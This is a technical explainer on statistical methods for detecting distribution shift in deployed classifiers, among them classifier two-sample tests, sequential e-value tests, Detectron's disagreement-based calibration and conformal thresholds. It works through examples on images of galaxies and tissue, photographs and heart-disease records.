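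Bansal and colleagues give exact figures for another task, in which a generative model reconstructs images of galaxies distorted by gravity. They compared samples from a correct model with samples from increasingly biased ones. The table gives the percentage of 50 test sets that each test flagged at the 5% level.

| Bias of the model | Weakening of g | Ordinary CTST | Multiple test | Uniform test, m = 50 |
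|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | None | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| 60% | None | 28 | 50 | 66 |
| 70% | None | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 100% | 80% | 40 | 74 | 86 |
| 100% | 90% | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| 100% | 95% | 6 | 16 | 2 |

Percentages near 50 have a standard error of about 7 points, so small differences between the tests may be due to chance. The gain from the multiple test is still substantial, and it requires no extra data. The uniform test is the most powerful when g is reasonably good, but it uses 50 times as many source inputs. It loses its advantage when g is almost random, and Bansal and colleagues recommend the multiple test in that case.

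### Testing a stream repeatedly

Repeatedly testing the same batch as it grows inflates the false-alarm rate, though more slowly than testing a series of fresh batches does. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) describes a sequential version of the test that uses e-values to avoid this. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so a large one is evidence of a shift.

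The simplest version works like the conformal betting described earlier, except that the bets are on labels. Each new input comes from the source or the target with equal probability, and g gives probabilities for the two labels before the true one is revealed. If g gave the true label probability π, the tester multiplies the accumulated evidence by 2π. When P = Q, each label is equally likely whatever the input, so the expected factor is

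$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-\pi) = 1$$

The product of the factors therefore has an expected value of 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, as *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also explains. The tester can check the product after every input and stop at any time. Once g has predicted an input's label, the tester can add that input to the training data, so no data has to be held out permanently.

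If g gives its preferred label a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, the evidence grows by an average of 8.6% per input and reaches 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, after about 36 inputs. If g has the 53.3% accuracy seen in the weekly road tests, and its probabilities match that accuracy, the evidence takes about 1,400 inputs to reach 20.

This version requires g's probabilities to be calibrated, not only to rank inputs well. If g is right 70% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, each correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1.9 and each mistake multiplies it by 0.1. The evidence then shrinks by about 21% per input on average, so the test is likely to miss the shift even though g's accuracy is well above chance.

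## How Detectron decides that disagreement is too high

Detectron looks for a shift by training constrained disagreement classifiers (CDCs), models meant to stay accurate on source data while contradicting f on the target batch. It then scores them on the same inputs it trained them to contradict f on. Its main statistic, the disagreement rate φ, is the share of inputs in a batch that at least one CDC labels differently from f. A high φ does not by itself show that the data have shifted, because a flexible network can memorise arbitrary labels for 10 or 50 inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues require the CDCs to stay accurate on source data and restrict their training, which limits memorisation but may not rule it out.

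Suppose the CDCs contradict f on 8 of the 10 inputs in a target batch. This is strong evidence of a shift if CDCs trained in the same way usually contradict f on only 3 of 10 inputs in unshifted batches, but it is ordinary if they usually contradict f on 8. Ginsberg and colleagues interpret φ on source data as a measure of how far the training data leave f's predictions undetermined, which varies by model and dataset. Detectron therefore has to measure the normal level of φ for each model.

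### A hundred unshifted batches

The calibration procedure repeats the whole of Detectron on data without a shift:

1. Draw n held-out source inputs and treat them as if they were a target batch.
2. Train a new set of CDCs to contradict f on those inputs while staying accurate on the source training data.
3. Record the disagreement rate on the same n inputs.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are B = 100 rates.
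5. Train CDCs on the real target batch, and raise an alarm if their rate exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 calibration rates.

Memorisation raises the disagreement rate in all 101 runs, so that increase no longer counts as evidence of a shift. This works only if the runs match in everything that affects φ, including the number of CDCs, the rule for stopping their training and the batch size. Batch size matters because CDCs can disagree with the original model more easily on 10 inputs than on 50, so a threshold set for one size is wrong for the other.

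The calibration inputs must not come from f's training data. If they did, the CDCs would have to match the correct labels on those inputs while also contradicting f on them. The calibration disagreement rates would then be too low, and unshifted target batches would look shifted.

### The threshold as a conformal test

The threshold works like the conformal p-value described earlier, except that each calibration score comes from a whole training run on a batch rather than from a single input. The analysis that follows does not come from Ginsberg and colleagues' paper.

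Suppose the target batch is unshifted, the 101 rates are exchangeable and no two are equal. The target's rate is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 101 (highest). It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration rate if its rank is 96 or higher, which covers six of the 101 ranks. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

$$\frac{6}{101} \approx 5.9\%$$

Moving the threshold to the 96th smallest calibration rate lowers the false-alarm probability to 5/101, or 4.95%. This is the same as requiring a conformal p-value of at most 0.05. Running 99 rounds instead of 100 also works, because the probability of exceeding the 95th smallest of 99 rates is exactly 5/100. Common statistical software computes the 95th percentile of 100 numbers by interpolating between the 95th and 96th smallest, which gives a false-alarm rate between 4.95% and 5.9%.

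The gap of one percentage point matters less than random variation in the calibration rounds. If the rounds are independent and the threshold is the 95th value, the formula from Bates and colleagues implies that false-alarm rates across hospitals follow a Beta(6, 95) distribution. About 18% of hospitals would have a false-alarm rate above 8%, compared with about 9% if the threshold were the 96th value.

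The rank argument holds even if the CDCs are bad at disagreeing with f. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, the loss that trains Detectron's CDCs can favour agreement with f where disagreement would serve the test better. They replaced the loss and repeated the test 500 times on heart-disease data with five levels of severity. The AUROC for separating shifted from unshifted batches rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 inputs and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With 50 inputs, the original loss already gave 0.995. The original loss therefore reduces the test's power, but the threshold remains valid because the calibration runs use the same loss.

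The bound on false alarms applies only when P = Q. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gives an example of a harmless shift under which a CDC can still disagree with f. Calibration on source data does not limit how often such a shift triggers an alarm.

### Ties in small batches

With 10 inputs, φ can take only 11 values, so many of the 101 rates are equal. Suppose that 88 of the calibration rates are 0.7 or lower, ten are 0.8 and two are 0.9. The 95th smallest is 0.8, so the target batch's rate must be at least 0.9 to exceed it. Only about 2% of unshifted batches have a rate that high. This makes the test conservative, with fewer false alarms than its nominal 5%, but it also misses shifted batches with a rate of 0.8.

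Ties cannot raise the false-alarm probability above 6/101, because at most six of 101 numbers can be strictly greater than 95 of the others. But they can remove the test's power entirely. If six or more of the 100 calibration runs contradict f on every input, the 95th percentile is 1.0 and no target batch can exceed it. A φ close to 1 on unshifted data is therefore a practical reason to stop training the CDCs earlier.

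Breaking ties at random would restore the lost sensitivity. In the example, the tester would raise an alarm for every batch at 0.9 or above and for a randomly chosen 30% of the batches at exactly 0.8. This would bring the false-alarm rate to 5%, although hospital staff may not welcome an alarm that depends partly on chance.

The result changes if a tie with the threshold counts as an alarm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a related detector that replaces the trained CDCs with random draws from a distribution over the model's outputs. For each batch, D3M records the highest disagreement rate between any draw and the model's average prediction. It raises an alarm when this rate equals or exceeds the chosen percentile of the calibration rates. In the example above, that rule would flag a rate of 0.8 and raise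 an alarm on about 12% of unshifted batches.

Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M flags every batch, shifted or not, when the draws are too random. They attribute this to the reference rates overfitting the held-out data. Ties would have the same effect, because once nearly every batch has a rate of 1.0, nearly every batch equals the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues guard against the problem by choosing settings that keep the measured false-alarm rate below the target.

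### The entropy version

Detectron has a second statistic that uses the models' probabilities as well as their labels. For each input, it averages the class probabilities of f and its k CDCs:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(f_c(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} g_{j,c}(x)\right)$$

Here f_c(x) and g_{j,c}(x) are the probabilities that f and the j-th CDC assign to class c. The input's score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. An ordinary ensemble's predictive entropy is calculated the same way, but here the CDCs have been trained to disagree with f.

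Suppose there are two classes and four CDCs, and every model gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99. If all the CDCs agree with f, the entropy is 0.056. It rises to 0.509 if one CDC contradicts f and to 0.674 if two do, though the disagreement rate counts both cases the same. Entropy does not always rise with disagreement. If all four CDCs contradict f, it falls back to 0.509, because the models are less evenly divided than when two do.

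Ginsberg and colleagues compare entropies with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. They first test the n entropies from each of the 100 calibration runs against those from the other 99, which gives 100 p-values for unshifted batches. They then test the target batch's entropies against the calibration entropies and raise an alarm if the p-value falls below the 5th percentile of those 100 p-values.

The second stage is necessary because the KS test assumes independent scores, and the entropies within a run are not independent. They all come from the same CDCs, so if those CDCs happen to learn to disagree unusually well, every entropy in the run can change together. As a rough illustration, if any two entropies in a run of 50 had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average would be 5.9 times what independence would give, and a two-sided test of that average at the nominal 5% level would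 raise an alarm on about 42% of unshifted batches. The KS test has the same problem, so its p-value is useful here only as a score to rank against other runs.

The ranking is almost, but not exactly, a conformal test. Exchangeability requires treating all 101 runs the same way, so each run should be compared with the other 100. But Detectron leaves out the target's entropies when it computes the calibration p-values. With 100 calibration runs, the difference should be small.

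Entropies rarely tie, so using them avoids the conservatism that ties cause in the disagreement test on small batches, but it improved detection only on larger batches. On new photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the disagreement version detected 37% of batches of 10, 54% of batches of 20 and 83% of batches of 50, while the entropy version detected 35%, 56% and 92%. The standard errors are 3 to 5 percentage points, so only the difference for batches of 50 is likely to be real.

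### Calibration batches from one finite pool

One hundred separate batches of 50 inputs require 5,000 held-out source inputs, and a tester with fewer has to reuse some. Ginsberg and colleagues had 120 for the heart-disease data. Two random batches of 50 drawn from those 120 share about 21 inputs on average, while a new batch from the hospital shares none with any of them. This overlap makes the calibration rates more closely related to one another than to the target's rate, so the 101 rates are not exchangeable even if P = Q.

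The pool may also be unrepresentative by chance. If it contains few inputs on which the CDCs can easily contradict f, all 100 calibration rates tend to be low, and so does the threshold. A rough calculation, also independent of the published papers, indicates how much this matters. Suppose φ behaves like an average over the batch, and the tester draws many batches of n inputs from a pool of N, without repeating an input within a batch. The false-alarm rate is then about

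$$1-\Phi\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N+n}}\right)$$

For a pool of 120, this gives false-alarm rates of 6.5% with batches of 10, 8.2% with batches of 20 and 14.6% with batches of 50. A pool of 1,000 gives 5.9% with batches of 50. These figures are only a rough guide, because Detectron's disagreement rate is not a simple average. The excess over 5% would appear only on fresh data, since further tests on batches from the same pool would still have a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

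Nguyen and colleagues draw D3M's calibration batches with replacement from one held-out set, and expect a false-alarm rate of α when the deployment data match the training data. Drawing with replacement reproduces more of the natural variation between batches, but does not correct for an unrepresentative held-out set. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 8.4% for batches of 50 from a held-out set of 120. Nguyen and colleagues specify a large held-out set, for which the error is negligible.

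### Why it is not a standard permutation test

Detectron's calibration batches contain only source inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues describe this calibration as a permutation test, but a standard permutation test would pool the held-out source inputs with the target batch, draw n inputs at random from the pool, and run Detectron on them as if they were the target. Each batch could then contain both source and target inputs.

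The standard test would solve the problem of the small pool. If P = Q, the 120 source inputs and 50 target inputs in the example are 170 exchangeable inputs, and the real target batch is a random choice of 50 of them. The rank argument then holds no matter how much the redrawn batches overlap.

To get that validity, the tester must train 100 new sets of CDCs for every target batch, whereas Detectron can reuse its calibration rates. The standard test may also lose power. In the example, each redrawn batch would contain about 15 target inputs on average. If a shift makes those inputs easy to contradict, they raise the reference rates too, so the real batch stands out less.

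### Theorem 1

Ginsberg and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects disagreement with covariate shift. Take a CDC g that has learned to agree with f on source data and disagree with it on target data. Then draw n new inputs from P and n from Q, none of which g has seen. Let D_P and D_Q be the numbers of these inputs on which g and f disagree. The theorem states that P and Q must differ if

$$\Pr(D_Q > D_P) > \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n}\right)$$

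The proof assumes that P = Q and shows that the probability cannot be so high:

1. New inputs from P and Q have the same distribution, so g disagrees with f on each with the same probability r. D_P and D_Q are therefore independent binomial counts with the same n and r.
2. By symmetry, D_Q is as likely to exceed D_P as the reverse. Each probability equals half of what remains after ties, or ½(1 − Pr(D_P = D_Q)).
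3. The probability of a tie is smallest when r = ½. It then equals the sum of the squared binomial coefficients divided by 4ⁿ, and that sum is the binomial coefficient of 2n and n.
4. Substituting this minimum gives the largest possible value of Pr(D_Q > D_P), which is the right-hand side of the inequality.

The third step needs some justification. A standard Fourier identity gives the probability of a tie as

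$$\Pr(D_P = D_Q) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\bigl[1-2r(1-r)(1-\cos t)\bigr]^n\,dt$$

The expression in square brackets is never negative, and for every t it is smallest at r = ½, where r(1 − r) is largest.

With one input from each distribution (n = 1), the bound is 0.25, the chance that the first of two fair coins lands heads and the second lands tails. It rises to 0.412 for n = 10 and 0.460 for n = 50, and approaches one half as n grows.

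The theorem concerns a probability, so a single comparison cannot establish whether there is a shift. Even without a shift, 10 target inputs can produce more disagreements than 10 source inputs up to 41% of the time. Estimating the probability would require many fresh pairs of batches, and therefore far more target data than Detectron is designed to use. The theorem shows that disagreement on unseen data can identify a shift, but it does not provide a test with a 5% false positive rate.

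The theorem also doesn't cover the version of Detectron that Ginsberg and colleagues use, which scores the CDCs on the inputs they were trained on. The first step of the proof fails for this version. Even when all the inputs come from P, so that there is no shift, a CDC might disagree with f on 6 of the 10 inputs it was trained on and on only 1 of 10 new ones. D_Q would then exceed D_P in nearly every repetition, far more often than the 41% that the theorem allows.

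Splitting the target batch would make the theorem relevant, but Ginsberg and colleagues avoid this because the batches are small. With 10 inputs, five might train the CDC and the other five test it. If the CDC disagrees with f on 10% of unseen source inputs, a binomial test at the 5% level needs at least three disagreements among the five test inputs, because two or more occur by chance 8% of the time. The CDC would have to learn from five examples to disagree with f on most of the other five.

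## Data and computation each detector needs

Detectron tests the whole target batch without splitting it, but it needs more labelled source data and far more training runs than the other detectors. The table uses Ginsberg and colleagues' settings where they exist. The entries for conformal calibration follow from the method.

| | Deep ensemble | Conformal calibration | CTST | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
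| Labelled training data | Yes, for every member | Only if the scoring model needs it | None | Yes, for f and every CDC, plus labelled validation data |
| Held-out source data | 1,000 images or 120 heart patients | At least 19 inputs for a test at the 5% level | As many inputs as the target batch | A pool for drawing 100 batches (about 120 heart patients) |
| Source data kept after deployment | Scores only | Scores only | Inputs | Inputs and labels |
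| Smallest useful batch | 1 to flag an input, about 10 to test a batch | 1 | About 50, unless the shift is obvious | About 10 |
| Access to f's weights | No | No, if f's outputs are enough for the score | No | Yes for neural networks, as a starting point |
| Models trained in advance | 5 for images, 10 for heart data | None beyond the scoring model | None | Up to 500 CDCs |
| Models trained per batch | None | None | 1 | Up to 5 CDCs |

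The batch sizes are approximate, because detecting a large shift takes fewer inputs than detecting a subtle one. Ten is the smallest batch that Ginsberg and colleagues tested. Of the 920 records in the heart dataset, 597 come from the source hospitals, in Cleveland and Hungary, and the rest come from the target hospitals. The researchers split the source records into 358 for training, 120 for validation and 119 for testing.

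Detectron trains new constrained disagreement classifiers for every target batch, so its users must keep the labelled training records for as long as they monitor the model. Nguyen and colleagues object that this requirement limits how widely such methods can be used, and their own detector, D3M, does not need the training records during monitoring. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor may never receive the training records or the weights. Without them, it could not run Detectron as designed, but it could still run a classifier two-sample test on its own patient records or calibrate the model's output probabilities.

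### The cost of 500 models

Detectron's calibration has 100 rounds, each of which trains up to five CDCs, for a maximum of 500. Within a round, each CDC trains only on the inputs where earlier ones still agree with f, so the round ends early if none remain. The threshold is valid only for one model and one batch size. A hospital that retrains f, or changes the batch size from 20 to 50, has to repeat all 100 rounds.

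On CIFAR-10, f trained for 200 passes through the training images, and each CDC trained for at most ten. Training 500 CDCs for all ten passes would take about as much computation as training f 25 times, but a CDC stops early if accuracy on the validation data drops by more than 5%. An ensemble of five takes as much computation as training f five times.

Ginsberg and colleagues also found that much less training can be enough. They trained each CDC on a single mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one update of the weights. Each mini-batch had 512 images, with up to 100 from the batch under test and the rest from the training data. After ten mini-batches in total, the disagreement rate separated shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. The difference in disagreement rate between shifted and unshifted batches was largest at about 50 mini-batches. Much longer training made the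 CDCs disagree with f on nearly every image, shifted or not.

With ten mini-batches per run, 100 calibration runs would process about half a million images, or 5% of the 10 million processed in training f. However, this experiment tested batches of 100 images, so it does not show that ten mini-batches are enough for a batch of 10 or 20, where the evidence is weaker.

### Outliers among the calibration data

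Held-out source data may contain inputs that do not come from P, such as records with the wrong units or patients from another department. These outliers usually make a conformal test flag too few inputs. Suppose 2 of 99 calibration scores belong to outliers and are higher than all the others. A test at the 5% level flags a new input only if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as its own. The outliers take up two of those four places, so the false-alarm rate falls to 3/98, or 3.1%, and the test misses more real shifts.

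Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. With m₀ ordinary calibration inputs and m₁ outliers,

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha - \frac{m_1}{m_0+1}\Bigl(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}[F_1]\Bigr)$$

where F₁ is the share of the outliers that score at or below the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate is below α whenever the outliers tend to score higher than ordinary inputs, as they should if the score is any good. If they score lower, false alarms can exceed α, but not by much. Even if all the outliers score below the threshold and make up 5% of the calibration data, the bound for a 5% test is only 5.3%.

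Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image tasks, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary data and images from other collections as outliers. They then tried a remedy called Label-Trim, in which a person checks the 50 calibration inputs with the highest scores and removes only the true outliers. The table gives averages over the six tasks for a test at the 1% level, with gains in power measured relative to the untreated test.

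| Outliers in the calibration data | False alarms, untreated | False alarms, Label-Trim | Gain in power, Label-Trim | Gain in power, all outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

Removing the highest scores without checking them also discards ordinary inputs that happen to score high, which lowers the threshold too far. In the same tests, this raised the false-alarm rate to between 1.7% and 3.6%. Checking 50 randomly chosen inputs and calibrating only on the good ones detected nothing, because 50 scores cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

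The proof that Label-Trim approximately controls false alarms requires that at most α(m + 1) inputs are checked, where α is the significance level and m is the size of the calibration set. With 120 calibration records and α = 0.05, the limit is six inputs.

The study covers tests on single inputs, but outliers could affect Detectron similarly. If CDCs can easily disagree with f on outliers, those outliers raise the calibration disagreement rates and therefore the threshold.

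### Records reused from training

Reusing training records for calibration has the opposite effect. As explained for ensembles, it makes the calibration scores too low, so false alarms rise.

A batch test makes the problem worse, because averaging removes much of the random variation but none of the bias. For example, if entropies on training and new records follow bell curves with the same spread, but average half a standard deviation lower on training records, a threshold set on many training records at the 5% level flags 13% of unshifted patients. A test at the same level that compares the average entropy of 20 patients with that of the training records raises a false alarm on 72% of unshifted batches.

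A CTST can reuse f's training records if its domain classifier starts from random weights and works on the raw inputs, because the test then doesn't depend on f. Ginsberg and colleagues started their domain classifier from f's weights, which requires source inputs that f was not trained on. Otherwise, the classifier might separate the samples by what f has memorised.

Cross-conformal methods use every record for both training and calibration. They divide the data into K parts, train K models that each leave out one part, and score each record with the model trained without it. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) adds that such methods can be less sensitive to an unlucky split. However, they require K rounds of training, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* notes that their guarantee is weaker than the exact one for separate calibration data.

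### Several hospitals in one pool

Pooling records from several hospitals gives more calibration data, but it breaks exchangeability if each target batch comes from a single hospital. Patients at one hospital share equipment, staff and referral patterns, so their scores tend to be high or low together. A random batch from the pool mixes hospitals and averages out these differences.

As a rough illustration, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each hospital and hospital averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. A test compares the average score of 20 patients with the averages of random batches from a large pool. If every target batch comes from one hospital, the test raises false alarms on about 15% of batches instead of 5%. At a hospital whose average is 0.3 above the pool's, the false alarm rate is about 35% every week, even though the hospital's records are in the pool.

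In the Detectron experiment on Camelyon17 images of lymph-node tissue, Ginsberg and colleagues pooled data from three hospitals as the source and used a different hospital as the target. Their 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies to batches that mix the three source hospitals. A batch from only one of them might trigger more alarms.

If the target batch comes from a hospital already in the pool, the simplest remedy is to calibrate on that hospital's records alone. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as Mondrian-style calibration. This method requires enough held-out records from every hospital.

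A new hospital has no such records. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, instead treat the hospitals or other groups as exchangeable with one another, and the members of each group as exchangeable among themselves. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that this is a weaker condition than ordinary exchangeability. Lee and colleagues use it for prediction intervals, but the same calculation gives a p-value for a patient from a new hospital:

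$$p = \frac{1+\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k}{K+1}$$

Here K is the number of calibration hospitals and a_k is the share of hospital k's scores that are at least as high as the new patient's. Each hospital counts equally, however many records it has. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 hospitals. With only three hospitals, the test could never raise an alarm at that level, even with 10,000 records from each.

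Before pooling its data with another hospital's, a hospital can also run the contamination test of Vejling and colleagues on a sample of the other hospital's data. They say such data may not match because of differences in X-ray machines and software.

### A clinic with 600 records

Suppose a clinic has 600 labelled records, about as many as the source part of the heart data, and wants to test each week's 20 new patients for shift at the 5% level. It could follow the heart-data split, with 360 records for training, 120 for validation and 120 held out.

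For a deep ensemble, the clinic trains ten networks on the 360 records and computes their entropies on the 120 held-out ones. The main drawback is that the model learns from 360 records instead of 480. Each week, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares 20 new entropies with the 120 old ones, and it detects a shift if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.33. A larger held-out set would help little because the test is limited mainly by the number of new patients. Holding out 240 records would lower the threshold only to 0.32 and leave just 240 for training.

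Conformal calibration can use the same split to flag individual patients. At an average false-alarm rate of 5% per patient, the clinic should expect about one false alarm a week among 20 unshifted patients. The actual rate varies between calibration samples. With 120 calibration scores, its standard deviation is 2 percentage points by the Beta formula of Bates and colleagues.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10% would need at least 199 calibration scores to be able to flag only one of 20 patients. With 120 scores, it flags either nobody or at least two patients. Ten-fold cross-conformal calibration would provide 600 scores, each from a model trained on up to 540 records. A ten-member ensemble would then require training 100 networks.

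With a CTST, the clinic can use all 600 records to train and validate f, and reuse 20 of them each week as the source sample. If half of each sample is held out, the domain classifier must correctly label at least 15 of the 20 held-out patients for the test to detect a shift. If its true accuracy is 70%, the test detects the shift in only 42% of weeks. Combining four weeks of patients raises this to about 98% at the same accuracy, but delays the alarm by up to a month.

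Detectron needs the full three-way split, with labels for the training and validation records. It requires training up to 500 CDCs for calibration and up to 260 a year for the weekly tests. Ginsberg and colleagues' boosted-tree model took less than five seconds to train on the heart data. At five seconds per CDC, calibration would take up to about 42 minutes and each weekly test up to 25 seconds. Because the number of patients will vary from week to week, the clinic should always test the most recent 20 to avoid recalibrating for other batch sizes.

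The small pool is a more serious problem than computing time. The false-alarm rate of about 8% estimated earlier for batches of 20 from a pool of 120 means four false alarms a year instead of two or three. A pool of 240 would lower the rate to 6.5% but leave only 240 records for training. Combining four weeks of patients works for the CTST but not here, because batches of 80 from a pool of 120 would have a false-alarm rate of about 23%.

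*Batch Predictive Inference* (2024) describes how to avoid overlapping batches by dividing the held-out data into separate groups, each the size of the target batch. The 120 records give only six groups of 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 14%. A test at the 5% level needs 19 groups, or 380 records, which would leave 220 for training and validation.

Whichever split it chooses, the clinic must not retrain f on all 600 records just before deployment. That would turn the held-out records into training records, and the thresholds for the ensemble, the conformal test and Detectron would have been set for a model no longer in use.

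## Ensembles, CTST and Detectron compared on image and tabular shifts

The clinic with 600 records could run any of these detectors, so its choice also depends on how often each one catches a real shift in a batch of 10 or 20. In the most direct comparison, Ginsberg and colleagues ran two ensemble tests, a CTST, both versions of Detectron and four other detectors on the same three shifts. Conformal calibration has no entry of its own because it sets a threshold for a score that another method must supply.

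### The three shifts

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected to imitate the CIFAR-10 test images. The two sets look very similar, but most classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 lose 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new one. The accuracy of the deployed model f, a ResNet-18, fell from 87% to 77%.

Camelyon17 consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, and f predicts whether the centre of each image contains cancer that has spread from elsewhere. The source images come from three hospitals and the target images from a fourth, whose equipment and methods produce visibly higher contrast. The accuracy of f fell from 93% on the source images to 81% on the target images.

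The UCI Heart Disease data describe each patient by nine measurements, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and f predicts whether the patient has heart disease. The source patients come from Cleveland and Hungary, and the target patients come from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Ginsberg and colleagues call this a shift between countries, although both groups include American patients. They measured how well f separates patients with heart disease from those without, using AUROC. From source to target, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For a small neural network it fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

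Each of these shifts harms f, so the comparison measures how often a detector flags harmful shifts but not how often it flags harmless ones.

### Results for small batches

Ginsberg and colleagues drew 100 random batches of each size (10, 20 and 50) from each target dataset. The table gives TPR@5, the percentage of those batches that each test flagged at the 5% significance level.

| Detector | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 20 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 20 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 20 / 50) |
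|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| CTST | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

The four other detectors were:

- Black-box shift detection, which applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of f's output probabilities. Its best result was 87%, on batches of 50 from Camelyon17.
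- Relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features in f's last hidden layer lie from those of the known classes, compared with their distance from the source data as a whole. It reached 89% on the same batches.
- Deep-kernel MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), which trains a network to measure similarity and then tests whether inputs resemble their own sample more than the other one. It also did best on Camelyon17, with 69% at 50 images. Its 42% at 10 images was the highest of any baseline there.
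- H-divergence, which fits one generative model to the source sample, one to the target sample and one to a mixture, then tests whether the mixture is harder to model. Its best result was 37%, on batches of 50 heart patients.

On CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues also tried the Projection Norm, a method for predicting a model's error on unlabelled data. It trains a new network on f's predictions for the target inputs and measures how far its weights are from those of a reference network. The Projection Norm flagged 11%, 17% and 39% of batches at the three sizes, fewer than the ensemble's entropy did, and needed about 500 images to reach 99%.

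The next table gives the lead, in percentage points, of the better Detectron version over the best of the seven baselines in the main comparison.

| Dataset | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4 (over ensemble entropy) | 4 (over ensemble entropy) | 18 (over ensemble disagreement) |
| Camelyon17 | 55 (over MMD) | 38 (over MMD) | 11 (over Mahalanobis) |
| Heart disease | 30 (over CTST and H-divergence) | 37 (over CTST) | 2 (over CTST) |

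Ginsberg and colleagues say that Detectron's improvement on Camelyon17 and the heart data is greatest with 10 inputs. That is clearly true of Camelyon17. On the heart data, Detectron's lead in percentage points is slightly larger with 20 patients, but its power is three times the best baseline's with 10 patients and only 1.7 times with 20.

CIFAR-10.1 shows the opposite pattern. The difference between two detection rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 4-point leads could easily be due to chance, and only the lead at 50 images is convincing.

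The paper also states that both versions of Detectron outperform every baseline on all three tasks, but its results support this only for the entropy version, which does so in every column. With batches of 50 heart patients, the disagreement version detected 82% and the CTST 98%, a gap of about four standard errors. When more closely spaced batch sizes were tested on the heart data, the CTST caught up with the entropy version at about 40 patients, and ensembles, black-box shift detection and Mahalanobis distance did so at about 100.

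### What a CTST learns from half a batch

Ginsberg and colleagues say the CTST is weak in small batches because its domain classifier trains on half of the batch and is unlikely to do better than chance on the other half. This explains the low figures at 10 inputs, but not why 25 heart patients were enough to train a good domain classifier when 25 photographs were not.

Suppose CTST uses as many source inputs as target inputs and holds out half of each. To detect a shift, the domain classifier must then correctly label at least 9 of 10 held-out inputs with batches of 10, 15 of 20 with batches of 20, and 32 of 50 with batches of 50. If its accuracy is the same for every batch of a given size, the detection rates on the heart data imply an accuracy of about 70% with batches of 10, 72% with batches of 20 and 76% with batches of 50.

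On this estimate, the domain classifier learned from five target patients most of what it learned from 25. The larger batches helped mainly because they left more patients for the test. This is plausible for records with only nine measurements, because a tree can separate two populations fairly well with a single cut-off on one measurement. The missing values may also have helped. Ginsberg and colleagues filled them in with estimates based on the other values, and a domain classifier could learn to recognise these estimates if they are more common in one group of hospitals.

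A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no single number separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1. The CTST flagged 3% to 4% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, close to what a domain classifier would flag by guessing. At these batch sizes, whole-number thresholds keep the false-alarm rate between about 1% and 3%.

The Camelyon17 results are harder to explain. The CTST flagged 59% of batches at both 20 and 50 images. By the same calculation, the domain classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% even though it had two and a half times as many training images. If its accuracy had stayed at 74%, the test would have flagged about 96% of the larger batches. Perhaps the network learned the difference well on some batches and not at all on others, which would not show in the averages. The paper does not discuss this result.

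### Why the ensemble's two scores differ

Ensembles do not have to learn anything from the target batch. They detected a shift on CIFAR-10.1 that the CTST missed, probably because they can train on 50,000 labelled photographs. The CIFAR-10.1 photographs are harder to classify, so the ensemble members tend to be less certain about them and to disagree more often.

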